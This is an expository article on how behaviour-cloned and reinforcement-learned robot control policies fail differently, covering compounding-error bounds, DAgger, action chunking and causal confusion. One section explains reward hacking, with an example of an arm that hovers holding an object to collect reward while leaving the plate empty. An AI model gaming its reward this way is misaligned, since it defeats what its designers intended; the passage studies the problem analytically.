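# Failure signatures that distinguish behaviour-cloned control policies from reinforcement-learned ones

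## What would it mean to infer a policy's training from its failures?

A control policy is the learned rule that maps what a robot, vehicle or game-playing program observes to its next action. Engineers train such policies in two main ways. In behaviour cloning, they record demonstrations of a task and train the policy to reproduce the recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, traces this approach back to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. In reinforcement learning, engineers let the policy act, score the outcome with a number called the reward, and adjust the policy so that its actions increase the reward.

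Researchers expect cloned and reward-trained policies to fail in different ways. They expect a cloned policy to accumulate small errors during a run, or to act on a cue that happened to accompany the right action in the demonstrations. They expect a reward-trained policy to score well without doing what its designer wanted, or to depend on an inaccuracy in its training simulator. If these expectations are right, one might also be able to infer how a policy was trained from how it fails. That inference requires comparing the two kinds of policy, not just listing the failures typical of one.

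### One task, two objectives

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning on a simulated task in which a robot arm must pick an object off a table and place it on a plate. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. At each step, it receives one image and the written instruction, and outputs a small movement of the gripper and a command to open or close it. One run from start to end is called a rollout.

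Cloning starts from demonstrations. Liu and colleagues generated theirs with a motion-planning program, though a person steering the arm would serve as well. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the training step by step. The engineer cuts the demonstrations into separate pairs, each consisting of an observation and the action that the demonstrator took there. The policy assigns some probability to each recorded action. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole set under the policy, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum that is easier to optimise. Training then looks for the parameters θ that make this quantity as large as possible:

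$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o)\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $o$ is an observation, $a$ is the action recorded with it, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid o)$ is the probability the policy gives to that action. If the demonstrator moved the gripper left and the policy gave that movement a probability of 0.5, the pair contributes about −0.69; at 0.9, it contributes about −0.11. The formula has no term for the plate or for whether the object ends up on it. Santana also points out that the multiplication treats the pairs as independent and so ignores the order in which the actions occurred.

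The reinforcement-learning objective is the expected sum of rewards over a rollout:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_T\,\big]$$

In this formula, τ is a rollout that the policy itself produces, $T$ is its length, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can reduce the weight of later rewards. Liu and colleagues gave their arm a reward of 1.0 for a successful placement and 0.1 for picking up the right object and keeping it in the gripper. The policy has no recorded actions showing which movement it should have made. Training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to less.

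Behaviour cloning trains a policy on situations that the demonstrator reached, while reinforcement learning trains it on situations that the policy reached by its own actions, including its clumsy early ones. Liu and colleagues plotted both sets of training paths and found that the reward-trained arm had moved through a wider part of the workspace, with more varied gripper orientations, whereas the paths used for cloning clustered along the motion planner's routes. Cloning also corrects the policy according to how far its action is from the demonstrated one, whereas reinforcement learning uses the reward.

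These differences usually occur together, but they don't have to. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, describes methods that combine them in other ways. Offline reinforcement learning uses rewards but learns from a fixed log of someone else's actions. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the policy acts, and then an expert labels each situation the policy reached with the action it should have taken.

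| | Demonstrated actions correct the policy | Reward corrects the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Situations come from existing records | behaviour cloning | offline reinforcement learning |
| Situations come from the policy's own rollouts | DAgger | online reinforcement learning |

If a failure arises only because the policy was never trained on the situations its own actions lead to, offline reinforcement learning should produce it too. The failure would then be evidence of where the training data came from, rather than of imitation. Below, "reinforcement learning" means the online kind unless stated otherwise.

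### Why one would expect two families of failure

When the cloned arm descends a centimetre to the left of the object, no recorded action shows how to recover, because the demonstrator was never in that position. The policy has to extrapolate, and if it does so badly, the next situation is even less like the demonstrations. The difference between the situations in the training data and those a policy meets when it acts is called covariate shift. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) cites Pomerleau's 1989 work as the source of the observation that a cloned driver's own actions produce such a shift. Santana lists several sources for the initial slip: a network too small to copy the expert fully, too few demonstrations, randomness in the environment, noisy sensors, and mistakes by the demonstrator. The resulting growth of small errors over a rollout is called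 compounding error, and theory can partly identify the conditions that determine how fast it happens.

The cloning objective also rewards any means of predicting the demonstrator's action. If the arm's previous movement predicts its next one almost perfectly, a policy can do well on the recorded pairs while barely using the camera. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine call this causal misidentification and argue that it often causes the trouble in unfamiliar situations. Spencer and colleagues argue instead that the policy has no hidden cause to misidentify in these experiments, and that the damage is another case of covariate shift, made worse by limited data or by a model that cannot represent the expert. Under both accounts, the policy should look accurate on recordings and go wrong when it acts.

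The reward-trained arm is better prepared for the centimetre's error, because it has probably missed to the left many times in training and learned which actions then lead to reward. Its weak point is the reward itself. Suppose a variant of the plate task gives 0.1 for every step of holding the object and 1.0 for placing it, ends the rollout on placement, and applies no discount. An arm that holds the object for ten steps and then places it receives 2.0. One that grasps it and hovers for forty steps receives 4.0 and leaves the plate empty. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for cases in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies,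 this is possible only when one of the two reward functions is constant. Training in simulation adds another weakness, because reinforcement learning strengthens tricks that rely on faulty contact physics as readily as it strengthens skills.

The theorem shows that, for some pair of policies, the proxy ranks the worse one higher. It does not show that training will produce the worse one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise notes that knowing a proxy is hackable does not settle whether the trained policy does good or harm. The argument about cloning has a similar gap, since a demonstrator who makes and corrects many small mistakes may leave enough examples of recovery for the clone to learn from. The training objectives therefore give reasons to expect each family of failure, but only experiments can show how often each occurs.

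### The test decides which failures can appear

An open-loop test gives the policy recorded situations and compares its actions with the recorded actions, so an error does not affect the situations that follow. In a closed-loop test, the policy controls the arm, so its actions, including its errors, determine what it observes next.

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) used behaviour cloning to train four types of policy to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, then compared their open-loop error on 25 held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 rollouts on a real arm. The type with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. This mismatch is partly due to the scoring, because the error covered a different number of future steps for different policies. But SmolVLA and π0.5 were scored over the same number of steps and had almost the same error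 after training on 200 demonstrations (4.98 and 5.11), and they succeeded in 38% and 73% of rollouts respectively.

Nearly all of that gap came from rollouts in which the arm never left its resting position. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. They may even make it harder to detect, since many recordings begin with a brief pause during which staying still is correct. Cowling's evidence comes from one task on one arm, but his explanation is general. An open-loop test covers only situations the demonstrator encountered, and a policy can end up in others.

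Other results also show that open-loop scores are useful but limited. *WorldToken* (2026) reports that, for 50 policies in a simulated kitchen benchmark, lower error on held-out actions generally went with higher closed-loop success but did not reliably rank checkpoints that were close together. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) reports that the diffusion policy that looked most robust to errors in its readings in open loop was the most fragile in closed loop. Inferring a policy's training from its failures therefore requires running the policy in closed loop.

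When a policy acts, covariate shift can also come from changes unrelated to its own mistakes, such as a new table, a different lamp or a shifted camera. Reinforcement learning offers no protection against conditions that its training rollouts never included. Some of Cowling's cloned policies moved the arm in 16 of 50 rollouts in brighter light, and in 2 of 50 in the dimmer light of his main tests.

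### What makes a failure a signature

Let C stand for the hypothesis that somebody trained the policy by cloning, R for the hypothesis that they used reinforcement learning, and F for a failure pattern that the policy shows in a specified closed-loop test. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

$$\frac{P(C\mid F)}{P(R\mid F)} \;=\; \frac{P(F\mid C)}{P(F\mid R)}\times\frac{P(C)}{P(R)}$$

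The rightmost fraction shows how much more probable cloning was than reward training before the test. The fraction to its left is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the failure among cloned policies divided by its probability among reward-trained ones. A failure signature is a failure pattern that is more probable under one training signal than the other, so its likelihood ratio differs from 1.

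Suppose that 90% of cloned policies miss a grasp at least once in the test and carry on to the plate with an empty gripper, and that 90% of reward-trained policies do the same. (Both numbers are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 1, so a tester who thought the two kinds of training equally probable beforehand should still think so afterwards. A textbook could fairly call this failure typical of cloning, but it gives no evidence about how a policy was trained. If only 9% of reward-trained policies failed this way, the ratio would be 10 and the probability of cloning would rise from 50% to about 91%. Even a failure that is quite rare among cloned policies can be strong evidence of cloning if it is much rarer among reward-trained ones.

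The inference also depends on how common each training method is. If 19 out of 20 policies of the kind under test are cloned, and one shows a failure that is ten times as probable under reinforcement learning, that policy is still about twice as likely to have been cloned as reinforcement-learned.

Estimating these probabilities requires counting policies, not rollouts. A hundred identical failures by one arm show how reliably that arm fails, but they all come from a single training run. Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed, and the four resulting policies started moving the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten rollouts. A tester who had only one of these policies could badly misjudge how often cloning produces a motionless arm.

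Work on goal misgeneralisation, where a capable policy pursues the wrong goal in new conditions, has already compared two explanations of the same behaviour. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* recounts a definition by Di Langosco and colleagues that depends partly on whether a policy's trajectories look more like those of a goal-directed policy or of one without goals. Inferring a policy's training history from a failure signature is harder than this comparison, which concerns only what the policy is doing now, because different histories can lead to the same behaviour.

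### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Cloned policies fail by doing X" can express three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

To test whether cloning causes a failure, an experimenter would change the training signal and hold everything else fixed. Cowling instead kept cloning and changed the data, which is nearly as informative. All four of his policy types learned from demonstrations, yet the share of rollouts in which the arm never moved ranged from none to 96%. Cutting the idle frames from the start of the recordings raised the success of the worst type from 2 in 40 to 34 in 70. Cloning therefore made those arms stand still only in combination with recordings of an arm at rest. Similarly, Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning gave excellent results on common benchmarks, where the policy had the capacity to represent the expert.

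Proof that cloning causes a failure doesn't establish how likely the failure is without cloning, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. An arm trained by reinforcement learning could also learn to stay still if its reward function penalises collisions and seldom rewards success, because staying still incurs no penalty. We can find out how often that happens only by testing reward-trained policies on the same task.

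A tester who does not know how a policy was trained must be able to recognise a failure pattern from outside to use it, even if its frequency differs greatly between training methods. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup, which "records an outcome, not its cause". The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp may not have suited the cup, or the movement may have come too late. The policy may also have been trained on both demonstrations and reward. Liu and colleagues, for example, started with a model pretrained on demonstrations and gave it 140 more before training it on reward.

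An auditor who receives a policy without its training records needs a failure that can be recognised from the policy's behaviour and is much more frequent under one kind of training. Whether the training caused the failure matters less, because a reliable correlation would be enough. It is difficult to find failure rates that apply to the policy at hand, because Cowling's results show that rates can vary enormously even among cloned policies.

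An engineer choosing a repair usually knows how the policy was trained and needs to find the cause of the failure. Gao and colleagues advise checking data coverage, the length of the history or action sequence, training choices and changed conditions before blaming an imitation failure on supervised learning itself. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off in which reinforcement learning can make such models more robust but requires far more expensive online training. The main experiments of Liu and colleagues took about 42 hours each on one high-end graphics processor. An engineer who took Cowling's motionless arm for a symptom of cloning might have switched to reinforcement learning, when trimming the recordings would have removed most of the problem.

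## When do a cloned policy's small errors compound?

A cloned policy's small errors may grow or fade over a rollout. Theorists have worked out how much compounding errors can reduce performance, and their results range from a loss that doesn't grow with the length of the task to one that grows exponentially.

### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a bound on the cost of imitation that grows with the square of the number of steps. The task lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the robot is off its path and 0 if it is on it. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$, $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ is the clone. In situations the expert reaches, the clone picks a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon_t$ at step $t$, and $\varepsilon$ is the average of $\varepsilon_t$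 over the task.

Until its first disagreement with the expert, the clone takes the expert's actions and so reaches the expert's situations. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the clone may be somewhere the expert never went, where its accuracy on the demonstrations guarantees nothing. In the worst case it pays 1 at step $t$ and at every remaining step. Adding up over all the moments at which the first disagreement could come gives

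$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon$$

The two factors of $T$ arise because the clone can make an error at any of $T$ steps, and each error can keep worsening performance for up to $T$ steps.

Suppose a robot has a 100-step task and a 1% chance of slipping at each step it spends on its path. If it can never return, the probability that it is off the path at step $t$ is $1-0.99^t$, which sums to an average of about 37 steps off the path over the whole task. If it instead corrects itself at the next step, each slip puts it off the path for only one step, and the average is about 100 × 0.01 = 1. The error rate on the path is the same in both cases, so the robot would score the same on an open-loop test.

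| Steps in the task | Average steps off the path, no return | Average steps off the path, correction at the next step | Ceiling $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.9 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 1 | 100 |
| 200 | 114.3 | 2 | 400 |
| 400 | 302.8 | 4 | 1,600 |

Lengthening the task from 50 to 100 steps multiplies the first robot's time off the path by 3.4, close to the factor of four expected from quadratic growth. Going from 200 to 400 steps multiplies it by only 2.6, because the robot has usually left the path early and spends nearly all the remaining time off it. No robot can be off its path for more steps than the task has, so the ceiling is uninformative in the longer tasks. Quadratic growth is a good description only while most rollouts contain no slip.

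*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites two constructions that reach quadratic growth, so no general proof can guarantee slower growth. In one of them, which Kääriäinen published in 2006, a program predicts a sequence using each output as input for the next. The formula for its mistakes matches a sequence in which one error makes every later output wrong until a second error reverses it. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, this gives about 29 mistakes, compared with about 37 if errors never reversed each other.

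### What one mistake costs

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also proved a bound for mistakes that an expert could put right. Let $u$ be the largest increase in total cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now compare two rollouts, one in which the clone hands control to the expert after ten steps and one in which it does so after eleven. They differ in a single action. If the clone chooses the expert's action at step eleven, the expected costs are equal, and if it chooses another, the second rollout costs at most $u$ more. Moving the handover one step at a time from the start of the task to the end covers the whole difference between expert and clone:

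$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

If a robot can return to its path at the next step, $u$ is 1 and the bound is 1, as in the example. On a cliff path, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic in $T$ again.

Here, however, ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, whereas in the quadratic bound it is the error rate in the situations the expert reaches. Plain cloning makes ε small only in the second sense. The value of $u$ depends on the task and the expert, but the clone's behaviour after a slip depends on its training. A cloned arm on an open table could therefore behave like the robot that never returns, even though nothing on the table stops it from returning.

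### Training on the policy's own mistakes

DAgger, the method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in the same paper, lowers the error rate in the policy's own situations. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task. The engineer records the situations and actions and trains a first policy on them.
2. The current policy performs the task. The engineer may let the expert's action replace the policy's at a random share of the steps, and this share shrinks from round to round.
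3. The expert labels every situation reached in step 2 with the action it would have taken there.
4. The engineer adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineer finally keeps the policy that does best in validation.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies has a cost of at most $J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single policy of the chosen type over all the situations gathered in the $N$ rounds. If no policy of that type can imitate the expert in so many different situations, $\varepsilon_N$ is large and the guarantee is weak. The proof also requires the loss to be strongly convex, which is true for the simple linear models in the experiments but not for deep networks.

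Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. A human steered with a joystick, and a linear controller learned to set the steering five times a second from a picture shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 pairs of picture and steering command. The plainly cloned controller did not fall less often when trained on more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly alike and contained few examples of recovery. SMILe, an earlier method that picks at random among the policies from all its rounds, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The DAgger controller almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

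In Ross and colleagues' Super Mario Bros. experiment, the clone got stuck in a situation missing from its training data. The expert, a planning program with access to the game's internal state, always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often ended up pressed against one and stayed there, because it had no examples of getting over an obstacle from that position. More demonstrations from the planner did not help. The stages averaged about 4,200 to 4,300 units in length. With DAgger, Mario travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage when the expert acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of the actions halved each round. Ross and colleagues suspect that the small difference came from the many early recordings of Mario stuck in one place.

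The same paper includes a task with much weaker feedback, in which a program reads handwritten words one letter at a time. Its previous guess supplies 26 of its 154 input features, and the image of the current letter supplies the rest. Training on correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy and DAgger gave 85.5%. A wrong guess changes little of the program's next input, so errors have little opportunity to compound.

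DAgger uses no reward, yet the kart stopped falling. The plainly cloned kart therefore failed because of the situations in its training data, not imitation itself.

### When longer tasks are no harder

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the extra factor of $T$ can disappear even without an expert on call. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the objective given earlier for the plate task. Suppose that the engineer has $n$ demonstrations and chooses among $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, and that the total reward of a rollout lies between 0 and $R$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the clone then loses no more reward, compared with the expert, than

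$$8R\cdot\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Task length does not appear in this formula. If a rollout earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise, $R$ is 1 and the bound is the same for a task of 50 steps and one of 5,000. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R=T$ and the bound grows linearly with task length.

The result requires the expert to be one of the candidate policies and to always take the same action in the same situation. It also requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step. Otherwise, the number of candidates grows with the length of the task, $T$, and the result depends on $T$ again through $\log|\Pi|$.

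The proof counts whole rollouts instead of steps. The expert and the clone behave identically until their first disagreement, so the share of rollouts that contain a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. Suppose the clone disagrees with the expert in 10 out of 1,000 rollouts of 100 steps each. The error rate per step is 0.01% if each of the ten contains one disagreement, and 1% if the clone disagrees at every step of all ten, but in both cases at most 1% of rollouts go wrong. The older calculation assumes the higher error rate and then multiplies it by $T$ as if each error occurred in a different rollout, but these two worst cases cannot occur together.

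This also explains why the result is compatible with the robot that spends 37 steps off its path. In the table above, the error rate per step stays at 1% as the task gets longer. Foster, Block and Misra instead hold the number of demonstrations fixed, and a demonstration of a longer task contains more steps to learn from. Under their conditions, the limit on the share of rollouts containing an error stays the same, so if errors are spread evenly, the error rate per step has to fall as the task grows. With 200 steps and an error rate of 0.5%, the robot that cannot return spends about 74 steps off its path, which is twice 37 rather than the roughly three times it would be at 1%.

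Episode length matters again when the conditions fail. If no candidate policy matches the expert and the best one errs at a rate $\varepsilon_{apx}$ per step, ordinary cloning can lose reward on the order of $RT\varepsilon_{apx}$, and more demonstrations do not remove this loss. If the expert acts partly at random and every step earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $T^2$, even for methods that can query the expert.

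Foster, Block and Misra tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and on the Atari game Beamrider. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded its rollouts at several lengths and gave the clone the same network architecture, so that a perfect copy was possible. Longer rollouts did not significantly increase the lost reward on either task. They scaled the rewards so that the total did not grow with length, which would hide linear growth but not quadratic growth. A person demonstrating a grasp meets fewer of the conditions than a network does, because people vary their movements and may rely on things that the robot's camera doesn't show. The experiments show that cloned policies need not compound their errors, but not how often they do when the demonstrators are human.

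### When a small difference grows

In a game with a few buttons, a clone can press exactly the one the expert pressed, but a robot's joint command is a continuous number, which a clone will almost always miss by a little. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this undermines the earlier bounds. In their example, a learner sees $n$ exact samples of a function with a slope of at most 1. It can reduce its error to about $1/n$, but in the worst case it still matches the function exactly almost nowhere. If ε is defined as the probability of any difference, it is 1 in that case, and $T^2\varepsilon$ exceeds the highest cost the task allows.

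A cloned policy's small errors compound when the differences they cause grow from step to step rather than shrink. Suppose a robot arm is 0.1 mm off its path and each step multiplies that distance by 1.05. The arm is 13 mm off after 100 steps and would be 1.7 m off after 200. If each step instead multiplies the distance by 0.95, the total never exceeds 2 mm, even if the clone adds a new 0.1 mm error every time. The clone's error on recorded data could be the same in both cases.

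Engineers call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance die away. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie show that cloning can be unsafe even when the robot is stable both without any control and under the expert's control. They construct a family of such systems in which the cloned policy's error in the expert's situations becomes small as demonstrations accumulate, but its error in execution is at least $1.05^T$ times as large, up to a fixed limit, where $T$ is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, the factor is about 130. The result covers every method that learns from the demonstrations alone and returns a policy whose action changes smoothly with the current situation, apart from noise that is the same in every situation.

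The proof uses two systems that respond differently to control, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations are too few to show which system the learner faces. Both systems are stable without control, so the learner could avoid instability by doing nothing, but then it would not reproduce the expert's actions. If it tries to reproduce them, it risks applying the wrong feedback for its system, which would enlarge each deviation. In a simulation of such a system, policies that sent random commands or no commands did worse than the learned policies at first but better later, because their errors did not accumulate.

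This is a worst-case result. It shows that every method of the kind described has some harmless-looking system in which errors grow exponentially, but it does not show that they do so in a typical robot. The result also applies to offline reinforcement learning. If the system is unstable without control, every method that learns only from the expert's recordings will face exponential error growth on some problem, whatever type of policy it returns.

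Walker2d's actions are also continuous, so by the argument of Simchowitz and colleagues, the guarantee of Foster, Block and Misra gives no useful bound there. The flat curve in that experiment therefore reflects something favourable about the walker and its data.

### What removes the growth

Many recent robot policies use action chunking, which means that they predict a sequence of actions and carry it out without looking at new observations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback from the policy. During a chunk, the deviation shrinks by itself, and the policy has fewer chances to react to it in the wrong way. The paper notes that this kind of stability is common when a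 policy commands the position of a robot's gripper, because a fast low-level controller pulls the gripper towards each commanded position.

Chunking does not help with systems that need constant correction, such as a robot that falls over unless it is kept balanced. For these systems, Zhang and colleagues analyse adding random noise to some of the expert's actions during demonstrations, so that the recordings include small departures from the path and the expert's responses to them. They prove that this prevents errors from growing exponentially, without further rounds with the expert, if the system is stable under the expert's control. In simulations of a running two-legged cheetah, plain cloning with enough noise matched more elaborate iterative methods. On a simulated humanoid, those methods, including DAgger, sometimes did worse than simple noise, partly because poorly trained policies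 led them into unhelpful situations.

A demonstrator can also provide variety without added noise. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove that plain cloning has limited compounding error if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert keeps the system stable. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of the task from human demonstrators, such as the shape of the hole a robot had to put a peg into. The demonstrators had to explore more, and policies cloned from them did better on new mazes and new peg shapes. The study tested new tasks, not recovery from errors, but it shows that changing the demonstrator's behaviour can change the clone's weaknesses even when the training method stays the same.

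The results do not contradict one another, because they measure different errors and keep different things constant as the task grows:

| Result | What counts as an error | What stays constant | Growth with task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | a different action in the expert's situations | error rate per step | at most quadratic |
| Ross and colleagues | a different action in the policy's own situations | error rate per step and $u$ | at most linear |
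| Foster and colleagues | a different action anywhere in a rollout | number of demonstrations | none if total reward is fixed, linear if every step earns reward |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | the distance between two continuous actions | number of demonstrations | exponential in some systems, up to a limit |
| Zhang and colleagues | the distance between two continuous actions | error on the demonstrations | not exponential, given chunking or noise and the right kind of stability |

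Zhang and colleagues describe stability as the continuous counterpart of the recoverability that $u$ measures. Both concern whether the effects of an error fade or persist. "Cloned" is therefore too broad a hypothesis for a tester, because errors are much more likely to compound in a policy cloned from clean demonstrations of a balancing task than in a cloned policy that sends position commands in chunks.

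### What a tester would see

A policy with compounding errors should imitate held-out demonstrations accurately but fail when it acts. An online reinforcement-learned policy is unlikely to do this in the environment where it trained, because its training score comes from its own rollouts and the failure would have appeared as low reward. It may well do the reverse, succeeding by a route that no demonstrator took and so matching the demonstrations poorly. However, offline reinforcement learning can also produce a policy that imitates accurately but fails when it acts, and so can a change between training and testing, such as a move from simulation to hardware. In cloned policies, the same pattern can also come from a misleading cue or an arm that never starts moving. To attribute the failure to compounding errors, a tester should look for a deviation that starts small and grows before the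 failure.

The accumulated cost of errors should also grow quadratically with the length of the task. The share of rollouts with at least one slip grows more slowly. In the worked example, it rises from 63% for 100 steps to 87% for 200, so someone who counted only successes and failures would wrongly conclude that errors do not compound. If deviations grow exponentially, failures appear suddenly. For example, a deviation of 0.1 mm that grows by 5% a step stays within a 10 mm tolerance for about 94 steps, and then nearly every rollout fails.

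A reward-trained policy can produce any of these curves. The calculation that gives 37 steps assumes only a constant chance of slipping and no way to recover, and both hold for a reward-trained walker on a narrow ledge. Later stages of a long task may also be harder. A cloned policy may show no such growth, as experiments by Foster and colleagues demonstrate. The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence about the training signal unless the tester knows that recovery was possible.

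To test this directly, a tester can push the robot's arm slightly off its path, by an amount the demonstrator could easily correct, and watch whether it returns. A reward-trained policy is more likely to return than one cloned from clean demonstrations, because its training probably included such recoveries. Of the three observations, failure to return should best separate the two kinds of policy, and experiments on cloned and reward-tuned robots have measured it. But a reward-trained policy can also fail the test if its training rollouts seldom included such displacements, and a cloned policy can pass if it was trained with DAgger, on noisy demonstrations, or by a demonstrator who often slipped and recovered. The test therefore shows whether training covered recovery, which is only indirect evidence of the training signal.

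### A cloned driver that seems to recover

A cloned policy might keep its small errors from compounding, as in a recent driving experiment, but it is hard to be sure. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) cloned the autopilot of the CARLA driving simulator from about 3.3 hours of recordings. The policy has 1.36 million parameters and sets throttle, brake and steering 20 times a second. On held-out moments of the same recordings, its steering differed from the autopilot's by 0.013 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Kieto reports that it then drove for hours on familiar and unfamiliar routes without a collision, and that it sometimes left the road, steered back and continued.

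At this rate, the car makes 72,000 decisions an hour. If it could never return to its lane, a 1-in-72,000 chance of slipping at each decision would give it a 63% chance of leaving the lane within the hour. The cloned car's steering is slightly off far more often than that, so if the report is right, the car's errors must mostly fade instead of building up.

Two features of the set-up probably help explain this. The policy receives 25 points along the centre of the lane, which the simulator calculates from its own map and the car's exact position. When the car drifts left, these points move right relative to the car, so steering towards them corrects the drift. The recordings also began with the car up to 0.25 m to one side and turned by up to 3°, so they contain some of the autopilot's corrections. Kieto compares this to adding noise to the expert's actions, although the purpose was to vary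 the routes. The training data included no recordings made specifically to teach recovery.

Kieto measured only the open-loop errors. Kieto watched the long drives and the recoveries but did not log them against a fixed set of routes, and the car was alone on the road. The study does not include counts of how often the policy left its lane or came back, or a comparison with a policy that lacks the lane points or the varied starts. It is therefore weak evidence that the policy recovers reliably, and it provides no rate to use in a likelihood ratio.

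Kieto proposes a recovery test that starts the car 1 to 3 m to the side of the lane's centre, turned by up to 30°. The test counts a recovery if, within five seconds and without a collision, the car gets to within 0.5 m and 5° of the lane and stays there for a second. It requires only control over the car's starting position, so it would work equally well on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

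## Does acting on a misleading cue point to imitation?

A cloned policy can also fail because it acts on a cue that accompanied the right action in training but did not cause it. Researchers first described this problem, called causal confusion, in imitation learning, but policies trained by reward also act on misleading cues. A tester therefore can't identify cloning from this failure alone and needs to know which cues point to which kind of training.

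### The brake light

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine use two imaginary cloned drivers to explain the problem. The drivers have identical networks and learn from the same recordings, but one sees the road and the dashboard, while the other sees only the road. A dashboard light comes on as soon as somebody presses the brake. Both drivers reproduce the recorded actions accurately, but the one that sees the dashboard does badly on the road because it has learned to brake when the light is on rather than when a pedestrian steps out.

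Suppose the recordings contain 10,000 moments, including 50 stops of 20 moments each, and the light shows whether the driver was braking a moment earlier. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on starts and finishes braking one moment late at each stop. It makes 100 errors, so it is 99% accurate on the recordings. When the policy drives by itself, the light stays off until the policy brakes, and the policy does not brake until the light comes on, so it misses all 50 stops.

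De Haan and his co-authors built this situation into five tasks: MountainCar (in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley), a simulated one-legged hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They gave the policy its previous action as an input, shown in the games as a small number in a corner of the screen. Comparison policies had the same architecture and demonstrations but did not receive the previous action. Every policy reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the comparison policies approached the expert's reward. The policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do so, or never did. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the comparison policy but played worse.

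The experimenters planted those cues, but ordinary inputs contain similar ones. De Haan et al. reprint results by Wang et al., who trained behaviour-cloned drivers in the video game GTA V with and without a record of the car's past positions. The driver with the record predicted held-out actions better, but it covered less distance (145 units against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the ranges of the collision counts overlap.

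### Reward can remove the cue

The remedy in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* is informative about training signals, because it leaves the demonstrations alone and adds a little reward. If an observation has $n$ separate features, the expert's action could depend on any of $2^n$ subsets of them. The method searches these subsets in three steps:

1. Train one network on the demonstrations while hiding a random subset of the features at each update. The network also receives a list of the features that are visible, so it learns a policy for every subset.
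2. Choose a subset, let the matching policy perform the task once, and record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression that estimates how much each feature adds to the reward or takes away from it, use it to choose the next subset, and repeat.

The regression is necessary because there are so many subsets. For Pong, another network first compressed each image into 30 features, which have more than a billion subsets.

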